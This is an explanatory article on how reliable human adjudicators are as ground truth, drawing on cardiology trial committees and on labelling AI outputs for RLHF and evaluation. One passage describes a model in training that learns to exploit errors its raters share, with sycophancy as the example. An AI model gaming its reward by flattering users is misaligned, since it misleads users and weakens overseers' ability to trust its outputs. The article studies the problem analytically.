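# How reliable are human adjudicators as ground truth for overseeing AI outputs?

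## What human adjudicators do in drug trials and in AI training

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. A person compares two answers from a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to write text of its own), marks an answer right or wrong, or decides whether an output breaks the rules. Developers store each verdict as data, called a *label*, and treat it as correct. The answers used as the standard for training or scoring a system are its *ground truth*. The term suggests more reliability than human labels have, because the people who provide them disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong.

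Medical researchers have used human adjudicators for decades. The result of a large heart-drug trial depends on how many patients in each group had a heart attack or a stroke, and in many trials a clinical events committee decides which patients did. The committee is a panel of experts who normally do not know which treatment a patient received. The Duke Clinical Research Institute in North Carolina reports having 90 such experts and more than 550,000 completed adjudications (*Clinical Events Classification*, 2025). Trial researchers have also studied these panels, though less thoroughly than those numbers might suggest. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (Seltzer, Turner and colleagues, 2015) found no widely accepted standard for how to run one.

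The word *adjudicator* fits both settings: a person whose verdict on a case goes on record as the answer.

### A suspected heart attack

The PURSUIT trial tested eptifibatide, a drug that stops blood platelets from clumping. It enrolled 10,948 patients with acute coronary syndromes, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart, at 726 hospitals in 27 countries. Its main measure was the share of patients who died or had a heart attack within 30 days. *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial* (Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, 2001) describes the trial's procedure for adjudicating heart attacks in enough detail to follow one patient through it.

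Suppose she joins the trial, receives eptifibatide or a placebo, and has chest pain again a few days later. The site investigator, the doctor who reports on her for the trial, states on a standard form whether she has had a new heart attack. PURSUIT's main result was not based on that statement, and her case could reach the committee without it. Computer programs searched the trial's database for the doctors' reports and also for raised cardiac enzymes (proteins that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood), suspicious electrocardiograms, repeat episodes of poor blood supply and urgent procedures to reopen arteries. The search was deliberately broad and picked out 5,005 patients, 46% of those in the trial.

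Staff then assembled her case file, which contained the report forms, discharge summary, enzyme results, electrocardiograms and a worksheet summarising them, with English translations where necessary.

The adjudicators follow written rules, which most trials set down in a charter. The rules can be very specific. The charter behind *High-dose intravenous iron reduces myocardial infarction in patients on haemodialysis* required a rise or fall in cardiac biomarkers, with at least one value above the 99th percentile. PURSUIT's threshold depended on whether the patient had just had a heart procedure. Enzymes had to exceed three times the upper limit of normal after a procedure to widen an artery, and five times after bypass surgery. In other circumstances, a single value above normal could count as supporting evidence.

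Two physicians read the file separately, and neither knew which treatment the patient had received. Hiding facts that could bias a verdict is called *blinding*. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common rules for drug trials, recommends blinding these committees in its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, even when the patients and their doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. In draft guidance from 2024, the US regulator, FDA, adds that members of the board that monitors a trial's safety should not adjudicate events, because they see results by treatment group. Physicians read separately because, as Seltzer and colleagues warn, one dominating personality can sway a panel that discusses every case together.

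If the two PURSUIT physicians agreed on a case, their verdict stood. If they disagreed, a committee of senior cardiologists who knew neither the treatment nor the first two verdicts decided the case by consensus. The committee also re-read 10% of the cases on which the physicians had agreed and found no systematic inconsistencies.

Trials vary most at the point where the readers split:

- In *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, two reviewers discuss the case, and the committee's chair settles it if they cannot agree.
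- The protocol *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’* has one adjudicator write out the reasons for a verdict and the other consider them. If that fails, a third adjudicator, who does not know the earlier verdicts, has the final word.
- In *Validity of Danish register diagnoses of myocardial infarction and stroke against experts*, a disputed file went to all four committee members, who then met to reach consensus.

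Seltzer, Heise and colleagues (2017), in *Use of endpoint adjudication to improve the quality and validity*, recommend that the minutes keep the original votes and the reasons for them, whatever the group later decides. The statistical analysis records only whether the patient had a heart attack. In PURSUIT, adjudicators confirmed a heart attack in 1,415 of the 5,005 suspected cases.

Khan, Usman and colleagues (2023), in *Endpoint adjudication in cardiovascular clinical trials*, think adjudication may be unnecessary when a trial counts deaths from any cause, but worth the expense for heart attacks, bleeding and other events that require judgement.

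### A pair of AI answers

Suppose a user asks a language model to explain a tax rule. The developer has the model write two answers, one short and correct, the other longer and friendlier but with a small mistake. An adjudicator reads both and picks the one she prefers. The developer stores the question, the winning answer and the losing answer together as the label. In this basic form, the label doesn't include her reasons or how close the choice was.

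One label does little by itself. A developer collects many and uses them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs people will approve. The reward model gives each answer a score, written $r(x, y)$ for question $x$ and answer $y$. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the usual link between scores and choices:

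$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the stored choices as closely as possible.

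The adjudicators take no part in the next stage. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the adjudicators who handled questions like the tax one usually chose the friendlier answer and overlooked its mistake, the reward model will tend to give such answers high scores, including answers that no person has read. Some developers skip the separate reward model. With direct preference optimisation, which *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) describes, the language model learns directly from the stored preferences, so the adjudicators' verdicts matter just as much.

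Researchers also use human verdicts to test models. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert annotators compared two answers to each of 150 prompts, one from a base model and one from the same model after further training. They saw the answers labeled only "Response A" and "Response B", the same kind of blinding as in PURSUIT, and the majority decided each case.

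Researchers also use past human verdicts to check *AI judges*, language models that give verdicts in place of human adjudicators. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used previously collected human preferences as ground truth and measured how often AI-generated verdicts matched them. Another check required numerical scores, which no person had supplied, so the researchers used scores from two large language models and an existing reward model as ground truth. The term "ground truth" therefore describes how an answer is used, whatever its source or quality.

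The remaining use is to review outputs that an automated monitor has flagged as possibly dangerous or against the rules. A person decides whether each flag was justified. PURSUIT's computer screening worked in much the same way, and the committee judged that 72% of the cases it flagged were not heart attacks. Reviewers of AI outputs should expect false alarms too, but their verdicts may immediately decide whether a particular output gets through, whereas the PURSUIT committee's verdicts were counted toward a total.

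### Three questions in the word "reliable"

People who call adjudicators reliable may mean that the adjudicators agree with each other, that their judgments are correct, or that their mistakes do not favour one side. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Agreement between adjudicators is the easiest aspect of reliability to measure. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), AI judges labelled which of two attempts at a task was better, and two human annotators independently checked a sample. The humans' agreement with each other ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 on kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The paper cites this as confirmation that the labels were reliable. It is good evidence that the two annotators read the scoring rules in the same way, but both could have missed the same flaw.

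An adjudicator's accuracy has two parts. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the adjudicator accepts, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that he or she rejects. Calculating either requires somebody to say which cases are true. In PURSUIT, the site investigators and the committee had the same written definition of a heart attack, yet they disagreed about 983 of the 5,005 suspected cases, and the verdicts alone can't establish which side to treat as correct. If the committee was correct, the site investigators had a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 95%, meaning that they missed most of the heart attacks but raised few false alarms. Treating the site investigators' verdicts as correct instead gives the committee a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 81%.

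Patients' later outcomes help in assessing the verdicts. A companion paper, Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues' *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments* (2001), gives deaths for each combination of committee and investigator verdicts.

| Site investigator | Committee | Patients | Died within 30 days | Died between 30 days and 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
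| Heart attack | Heart attack | 599 | 22.0% | 5.7% |
| No heart attack | Heart attack | 816 | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Heart attack | No heart attack | 167 | 24.0% | 2.3% |
| No heart attack | No heart attack | 9,366 | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The 816 patients in the second row had heart attacks according to the committee alone. Their later death rate was close to that of patients whom both sides counted and well above that of patients whom neither did, so the committee was detecting something that mattered. This doesn't prove that each of the 816 had a heart attack, since raised enzymes may simply mark sicker people. The third row is harder to interpret. It has many early deaths partly because the "heart attack" was often a sudden death with no supporting test results, and 2.3% of 167 patients is only about four people.

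Mahaffey's team also explains why the treating doctors missed so many. A third of the 816 had raised enzymes but no other sign of trouble. Doctors often dismiss such results as "enzyme leaks", and they are reluctant to diagnose a heart attack in their own patients.

An adjudicator can make many errors without favouring either treatment, or only a few that all favour the new drug. Errors that favour one of the things being compared are called *differential*. They are the most serious kind in a trial, and blinding exists mainly to prevent them. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites earlier reviews in which assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. In contrast, *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* reports on one trained assessor who graded disability after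 stroke. Compared with the committee, the assessor gave 7.2% of patients a higher score, meaning worse disability, and 3.4% a lower one. This tendency to overrate disability was equal in both treatment groups, and the estimated effect of the treatment did not change.

### Where the two settings part

The committee's verdicts in a drug trial do not change the drug. Eptifibatide was the same molecule after 5,005 reviews as before the first. A language model in training changes in response to what its adjudicators approve, so it can learn to exploit any weakness they share. A familiar example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. How verdicts affect behaviour is not always obvious. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which people nearly always prefer the answer that agrees with the user, but the reward model gives agreeing answers a lower score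 on average. This is possible because the scores depend both on how often an answer is preferred and on how large a score gap is needed to explain the rare cases in which it is not. The contrast with medicine is weaker in testing, because a model under test stays fixed, but it returns if the developer uses the results to choose what to train next.

A trial also needs only a correct average comparison. Suppose 100 patients on placebo and 80 on the drug have heart attacks, and the committee misses a fifth of them in each group. It counts 80 and 64, and the drug still appears to prevent one heart attack in five. The experts whose discussions Seltzer and colleagues report saw no convincing evidence that a committee adds significant value for the main cardiac outcomes when cardiologists run a blinded trial, since reclassifying individual patients seldom changes the overall conclusion. This is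 reassuring for someone comparing two AI models on several hundred prompts, but less so for someone reviewing a flagged output, who needs that particular verdict to be right. It is also less reassuring for someone training a reward model, which learns consistent mistakes in the individual labels as readily as anything else.

Finally, most questions about clinical events, such as whether heart muscle died, have a correct answer even if the tests are poor. But clinicians can still disagree about a diagnosis. When PURSUIT's cardiologists reviewed 540 heart attacks that only the committee had identified, leaving out those that followed artery procedures or bypass surgery, they judged that only some clinicians would agree with the diagnosis in 98 of them. Questions about causes can be harder to settle. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports 88% agreement between adjudicators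 and site investigators on the broad cause of death in one trial, and 54% in another on whether a serious medical event was related to the treatment. The gap is wide, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the second question offered five grades of likelihood.

Some AI outputs can be checked against a fact, as a heart attack can. A program, for example, either runs or crashes. Many other outputs can't be checked this way. Two people who choose different answers to the tax question may both be reporting their preferences accurately, one for brevity and the other for warmth. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that RLHF methods nonetheless assume a single reward function that represents everyone's combined preferences. When two cardiologists disagree in a trial, usually at least one of them has misread the case, but two people comparing AI answers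 may disagree only because they want different things. The stored labels don't distinguish errors from differences in preference.

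## Measuring how far adjudicators agree

Researchers measure agreement by having two or more adjudicators judge the same cases separately and counting how often their verdicts match. This count can overstate agreement because some verdicts match by chance. Two people who each accept 90% of cases at random will match on about 82% of them. Kappa corrects for chance matches, and can be calculated by hand using numbers from a heart trial that two committees judged.

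### Kappa in the TECOS trial

The TECOS trial compared sitagliptin, a diabetes drug, with a placebo in 14,671 patients who had diabetes and cardiovascular disease. A committee led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute decided which patients had been hospitalized for heart failure, a particular worry with this class of drug. After feedback from the FDA, the manufacturer engaged a different academic group, the TIMI Study Group in Boston, to judge all the suspected cases again. The TIMI adjudicators followed the same charter with two additions, and they did not know the patients' treatments or the Duke verdicts. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* (Scirica, Im and colleagues, 2022) compares the verdicts on the 998 cases that both committees judged.

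| | TIMI: heart failure | TIMI: not heart failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke: heart failure | 590 | 102 | 692 |
| Duke: not heart failure | 71 | 235 | 306 |
| Total | 661 | 337 | 998 |

The committees agreed on 590 + 235 = 825 cases, or 82.7%. The formula for kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share that chance would produce if each committee had handed out its own number of yes and no verdicts at random. Duke said yes to 69.3% of the cases and TIMI to 66.2%. At random, both would say yes in 0.693 × 0.662 = 45.9% of cases and both would say no in 0.307 × 0.338 = 10.4%, which makes 56.3% in total. So

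$$\kappa = \frac{0.827 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 0.60$$

Chance alone would have produced matching verdicts for about 562 patients. That left 436 patients on whom the committees could improve on chance, and their verdicts matched for 263 of them, or 60%.

A common convention from Landis and Koch calls kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so TECOS, at 0.60, falls just short. Scirica and colleagues call the raw agreement of 82.7% high. Neither label helps much in deciding whether the verdicts are good enough for a particular use.

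Duke and TIMI also worked differently. TIMI judged the cases more than five years after Duke, could ask the hospitals for further documents, and in many cases had clinical data that Duke had lacked. Duke had used an algorithm for part of the work, while TIMI's physicians reviewed every case themselves. The kappa of 0.60 therefore measures how well the whole procedure could be repeated, and two cardiologists reading identical files might have agreed more often. As in PURSUIT, we can't tell from the 173 split verdicts which side was correct. The trial's finding was the same with either set of verdicts. The rate of heart failure admissions on sitagliptin was 1.00 times the placebo rate by Duke's verdicts and 0.94 times by TIMI's, and neither figure differed reliably from 1.

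### Disagreement over causes of death

Adjudicators also disagree within a single committee. In MOST, a trial in patients with a disorder of the heart's natural pacemaker, physicians on the committee classified 404 deaths by broad cause (cardiac, non-cardiac or unknown) and then by a narrower category. The two physicians who reviewed each death disagreed on the broad cause in 64 cases and only on the narrower category in another 63, which together make up 31.4% of the deaths.

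Kappa was again 0.60, although raw agreement was only 69%, compared with 83% in TECOS. Two readers are less likely to agree by chance when there are more categories, and a kappa of 0.60 here implies chance agreement of only about 21%. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.66. When the full committee settled the disagreements, it sided with one of the two readers in 85.9% of them and chose an answer that neither had given in the rest.

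Some of these disagreements come from how adjudicators handle missing information. The RECORD trial compared rosiglitazone, another diabetes drug, with older treatments, and the FDA later required a new review of its results. Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013), in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, report that the original committee and a new one at Duke classified the same 251 deaths and disagreed about 52 (21%). In 17 cases the original committee had attributed the death to cancer and Duke recorded the cause as unknown. These patients typically had a cancer diagnosis but no recent follow-up. Unlike Duke's physicians, the original committee tended to assume that the cancer had killed them.

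Either rule is defensible, but the choice mattered because the trial's analysis counted deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular. A line in the charter on how to handle deaths with too little information might have removed the disagreement, but better-trained readers would not have. Such deaths were common. When Duke's physicians applied newer FDA definitions, they thought only 45.5% of the deaths came with enough information to classify.

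### When the event is rare

Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly every case has the same answer. The ENOS trial tested skin patches of glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, in people who had just had a stroke. Site investigators, who knew the treatment, reported serious medical events and graded how likely the treatment was to have caused each one, on a five-step scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". A central adjudicator who did not know the treatment then graded the same event. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results* (Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) compared the two grades for 1,452 events.

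If "probably" and "definitely" count as caused by the treatment, the investigators and central adjudicators agreed on 1,432 events, or 99%. But for 1,420 of those, neither side blamed the treatment. Of the 32 events that at least one side blamed on the treatment, both blamed it for only 12. Someone who marked every event "not caused" would have matched the central adjudicators on 1,435 events, three more than the investigators did.

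Kappa for this comparison is 0.54, which suggests weaker agreement than the raw 99%. Both figures also depend on how the researchers group the same doctors' verdicts. If "possibly" also counts as caused by the treatment, raw agreement falls to 90% and kappa to 0.33, and the two sides agree on 45 of the 192 events that either attributed to the treatment. With all five grades kept separate, raw agreement is 56% and weighted kappa is 0.31. Even these figures may overstate agreement, because the central adjudicators saw the investigator's report and confirmed or changed its grades.

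Kappa is also imprecise when events are few. In *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*, two reviewers judged whether COVID-19 had caused a heart attack. Both said yes in 4 cases, both said no in 128, and they split on 5. Kappa was 0.60, as in TECOS, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 0.92. The interval is wide because only nine patients got a yes from at least one reviewer, whereas the TECOS figure comes from hundreds of cases of each kind.

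The same problem affects the expert answers used to test AI systems. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, experts answered questions about cancer patients' records to create a reference for an AI system. On one set of 40 questions, they agreed 75.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 because most of the answers were negative. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of AI health advice, two physicians agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 62% for the cancer records and 50% for the health advice.

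Some researchers think kappa overcorrects in such cases. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that summarise clinical evidence, reports two other measures alongside kappa because most of its criteria are usually met. One is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less steeply when one answer dominates. The other is macro-F1. For two adjudicators, the F1 for "yes" is twice the number of yes verdicts they share, divided by the total number of yes verdicts from both. In ENOS this is 24/44 = 0.55 for "caused" and 0.99 for "not caused". Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.77, so the rare answer counts as much as the common one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, uses macro-F1 for the same reason.

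No single number fully describes agreement. A table of four counts, like the one for TECOS, lets readers calculate any of these measures and see how many disagreements went in each direction.

### Experts grading AI outputs

Published agreement among experts who grade AI outputs ranges from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. Most of the variation seems to come from differences in the questions they are asked.

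The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a test in which physicians decide whether an AI answer to a health question meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of verdicts were favourable, chance would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is a little under 0.4. That is well below the kappa for TECOS, although raw agreement is only about five percentage points lower.

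Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders changed the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The disagreement was mostly specific to the case. Physicians agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and split on those in between. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since the researchers measured an answer's quality from the same verdicts, but a weaker version remained after a correction. According to *ClinConsensus*, borderline answers are often broadly plausible but leave out when to seek emergency care, which medicines to avoid or how to follow up.

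Smaller studies show that agreement depends heavily on the standard each expert applies. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026), three physicians marked 79 AI answers about patients' health records as correct or incorrect. Their Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two raters) was 0.566. In a separate check on 100 answers, one physician accepted any answer whose core matched the reference, while another required a complete match. The lenient physician accepted 26% of the answers and the strict one 13%, and their kappa was 0.559. In one case, the AI system had named one of five recommended cancer screenings, and only the lenient physician accepted the answer. Almost all of their 14 disagreements were cases where the lenient physician accepted an answer the strict one rejected, so most would disappear if both used the same rule for partial answers.

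*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked a sharper question and found far better agreement. An AI system played a doctor while a simulated patient pressed for a brain scan, an antibiotic or an opioid that guidelines advised against. Two physicians read 95 of the conversations and decided, among other things, whether the AI doctor had given in. Their kappa on that question was 0.936. It left little room for disagreement, because a reader can point to the line where the AI doctor agreed to the request. The physicians were less consistent about whether the AI doctor had dodged the request, which one of them saw in 5 conversations and the other in 10.

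Two tests of professional work show the contrast on a common scale. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers had professionals compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations, some by AI models and some by people. A typical comparison took more than an hour. The agreement measure scores a preference for the AI model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and then takes

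$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\big]$$

for two experts' scores $H_1$ and $H_2$. A tie against a win therefore earns half credit, which makes $A$ neither plain agreement nor kappa. The experts scored 70.8%. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, chance would give 50%, and 70.8% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

*MKA* (2026) applied the same measure to AI agents' work on professional tasks and reported 99.8% agreement among its experts. The results differ because *MKA* limited this check to factual, quantitative and structural requirements that could be passed or failed, while the *GDPval* experts also weighed style, layout and relevance. The 99.8% is good evidence that experts can verify a specific requirement reliably, but little evidence of how they would judge the work as a whole.

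Adjudicators agree even less closely when they give scores on a scale. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently scored AI answers to business questions, and only 46.7% of the pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other.

Patwardhan and colleagues also found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work experts could most easily tell from a human's. This fits the HealthBench result. As models improve, more comparisons become close, and experts may agree less about this year's outputs than they did about last year's. Agreement figures therefore go out of date, and a developer has reason to measure them again with each new model.

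### How an AI judge can match the experts better than they match each other

Several of these studies also compared an AI judge with the experts. The table also includes MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks, with figures as cited in *EvidenceAgentBench*. MedHELM reports agreement as an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when numerical ratings match perfectly.

| Study | Measure | Experts with each other | AI judge with experts |
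|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | Kappa | 0.566 | 0.911, against the majority |
| Peng and colleagues | Kappa for giving in | 0.936 | 0.957 and 0.936, against each physician |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement with half credit for ties | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *MKA* | Same measure, without ties | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |

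In Basu's study, the AI judge matched the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of the answers, with a kappa far above the physicians' own. This comparison favours the judge, because a majority verdict contains fewer individual slips than any one expert's verdict, so the result doesn't show that the judge is better than a physician.

Suppose three experts are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them match when both are right or both are wrong:

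$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

The majority is right when at least two of the three are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

An AI judge that is also right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the experts', matches the majority in 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 88% of cases. That is six points more often than the experts match each other, even though the judge and each expert are equally accurate. A perfect judge would match the majority 97% of the time.

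A fairer test would score both the AI judge and each physician against the verdicts of a separate group of physicians.

Differences in strictness can produce the same effect. In Basu's check with the strict and lenient physicians, the AI judge accepted 14% of the answers, almost the same share as the strict physician. Its kappa was 0.957 with the strict physician and 0.572 with the lenient one. Basu had chosen the strict standard in advance, so it is reasonable to treat the higher figure as the main result. But the judge closely matched only the strict reading of "correct", and a developer who wanted the lenient reading would have found the same judge mediocre.

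### The limit that disagreement puts on scores

When a developer scores an AI system against human verdicts, the system loses marks for correct answers wherever the humans are wrong. A perfect system's score therefore equals the adjudicators' accuracy. Nobody can observe that accuracy directly, but researchers can estimate it from how often adjudicators agree with each other, if they make strong assumptions.

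Take the TECOS committees and assume that every case has one right answer (which many questions about AI outputs do not), that each committee is right with the same probability $p$ on every case, and that they err independently. They match when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.827$$

which gives $p \approx 0.90$. The equation has another solution, $p \approx 0.10$, in which both committees are nearly always wrong. One rules that out from knowing something about cardiologists, since the agreement figure fits it equally well.

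So a system that classified all 998 admissions perfectly would score about 90% against either committee, and the developer would record some 96 errors that were really the committee's. For a system that is right with probability $q$ and makes its own independent mistakes, the expected score is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 0.904, a system exactly as accurate as a single committee scores 82.7%, the same as the committees' agreement with each other, and one that is right 95% of the time scores about 86%. On these assumptions, a system more accurate than a single adjudicator or committee can score above the level of human agreement, even though developers often treat that level as the ceiling for an AI system and *MKA* uses that word. Going from the committees' level to perfection adds almost ten points of accuracy but fewer than eight points of score.

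The weak point is the assumption that the two committees make mistakes independently. When a yes-or-no question has a right answer, exactly one committee is wrong in each split verdict. The 173 splits in TECOS therefore account for 173 mistakes, an average of 86.5 per committee. Any other mistakes were made by both committees on the same patient, so they look like agreement. If there were no such patients, the committees' average accuracy would be 91.3%. If the committees made mistakes independently, there would be about nine. But if both committees misjudged the same 100 patients, their average accuracy would be only 81.3%, and every number in the table would be unchanged.

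Both committees worked from the same charter and largely the same records, so a missing scan or a flawed definition could lead both to the same mistake.

Agreement can therefore set an upper limit on adjudicators' accuracy, but it can't show that they reach it. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves such a limit for panels of any size, assuming that when one annotator is right, the others are at least as likely to be right as usual. For a large panel, the limit approaches the square root of the average agreement between members, so 82.7% agreement gives a limit of 91%. The theorem gives no lower limit. Latent class models estimate each adjudicator's accuracy from the pattern of verdicts alone but, like the theorem, usually need an assumption about shared errors.

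*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that an AI system's labels may match a human reference more often without matching the truth more often. In the example with 100 shared mistakes, a perfect system would score about 81%, while a system that repeated those mistakes but was otherwise perfect would score about 91%. A third committee with the same habits would not expose the problem, but evidence from outside the panel might, such as the later deaths that helped to assess the PURSUIT verdicts or, for an AI-written program, the result of running it.

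## Deciding whether the question has one right answer

The accuracy estimates for TECOS rest on the assumption that each patient either had heart failure or didn't. Many questions about AI outputs have no single right answer of this kind. When adjudicators disagree, a developer needs to know why, because adding more adjudicators resolves some kinds of disagreement but only shows the extent of others.

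### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest cause is a slip by someone who had the evidence and understood the question. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. A chatbot only repeated the user's prompt, and the same person scored this answer 47 out of 100 one time and 1 another time.

When evidence is missing, even careful adjudicators can only guess, as RECORD's committees did about cancer patients with no recent follow-up. A vague definition lets two people apply different rules to the same evidence, as Basu's strict and lenient physicians did. Adjudicators may also hold different values or belong to different schools of thought in their profession, in which case they would still disagree even if they had a full case file and a clear question.

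| Cause | What more adjudicators do | What better rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Outvote it, if slips are independent | Help a little, by making the task easier to follow |
| Missing evidence | Add more guesses | Make the guesses uniform, though not correct |
| Vague definition | Show how people read it | Cure it |
| Difference of values or school | Show how common each view is | Produce agreement by choosing one view |

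Asking the adjudicators who disagreed often reveals the cause of a split verdict. If one of them changes their verdict on rereading the case, their first verdict was a slip. If both name a document that would settle the case, evidence was missing. If they agree once somebody clarifies the rule, the rule was vague. Any disagreement that remains probably reflects a difference of values or professional outlook. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend examining disagreements in a small pilot study.

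Kraus and Kroll call disagreement "noise" when it hides a true label and "signal" when it reflects the labellers' beliefs and experience. If two people count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a sentence is sexist, the disagreement may be partly noise and partly signal.

They also warn against trying to resolve disagreement with ever more detailed rules. They retell how a team at UCLA sorted television programmes by type of violence and worked hard to get its labellers to agree. The labellers did agree, but they put America's Funniest Home Videos in the same category as the crime drama Walker, Texas Ranger, which few viewers would have done.

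### How the definition of a heart attack changed the EXCEL result

The EXCEL trial compared bypass surgery with stents (small tubes that hold an artery open) for treating a narrowed left main coronary artery. Its main outcome was death, stroke or heart attack. According to *Five year outcomes after PCI or CABG for left main coronary disease* (2019), this occurred within five years in 22.0% of the 948 stent patients and 19.2% of the 957 surgery patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.9 to 6.5 percentage points, so the trial found no reliable difference.

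Both procedures can damage heart muscle and raise the level of CK-MB, a cardiac enzyme, so somebody has to decide how much damage counts as a heart attack. The review *Mechanisms and Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction* describes EXCEL's rule. A CK-MB level more than ten times the upper limit of normal counted as a heart attack by itself. A level more than five times the limit counted if an electrocardiogram, a scan or an X-ray of the arteries supported the diagnosis.

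The more widely used "universal definition" always requires supporting evidence, and its enzyme threshold is lower for stents than for surgery. Two surgeons quoted in Cleveland Clinic's *Final EXCEL results on revascularization choice in left main disease* complained that EXCEL had doubled the threshold for stents and left the one for surgery alone. The review gives the share of patients who had a heart attack linked to the procedure under each definition:

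| Definition | Stents | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL's own | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Universal | 4.0% | 2.2% |

Surgery looks worse than stents in the first row and better in the second, although the patients are the same. This reversal can happen without anyone misreading a case. The definition had an even larger effect in an earlier trial, SYNTAX, where the rate after surgery was 2.4% under the trial's own definition and 16.5% under a later one that relied mainly on enzymes.

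The EXCEL leadership (2020) defended a single enzyme threshold by arguing that other signs of a heart attack are hard to detect after surgery. Bandages interfere with electrocardiograms, painkillers and breathing tubes mask chest pain, and doctors almost never order the relevant scans. A committee that required such signs would miss heart attacks mainly in the surgery group.

The main critic was David Taggart, who chaired the trial's surgical committee and took his name off the five-year paper. According to MDedge's *Is the tide turning on the ‘grubby’ affair of EXCEL*, he objected that surgeons handle the heart more, so enzymes rise after surgery even without a true heart attack.

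Taggart (2020), in *Response by David Taggart, MD, PhD to the EXCEL Statement*, also says he had accepted EXCEL's new definition only alongside the universal one. The protocol called for results under both definitions, but the three-year and five-year papers gave them only under EXCEL's. The EXCEL leadership replied that most patients had no measurements of troponin, the protein they said the universal definition relied on. Taggart pointed out that the universal definition accepts CK-MB when troponin is unavailable.

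The BBC obtained leaked three-year data from the EXCEL trial and, MDedge reports, calculated that the main outcome favoured surgery under the universal definition of a heart attack. The trial's leaders called the leaked figures inaccurate. In July 2020 the investigators published five-year figures that used the same definition and showed about twice as many heart attacks with stents as with surgery. By then the European surgeons' association (EACTS) had withdrawn its support for the treatment guidelines on this disease, according to its *Statement*.

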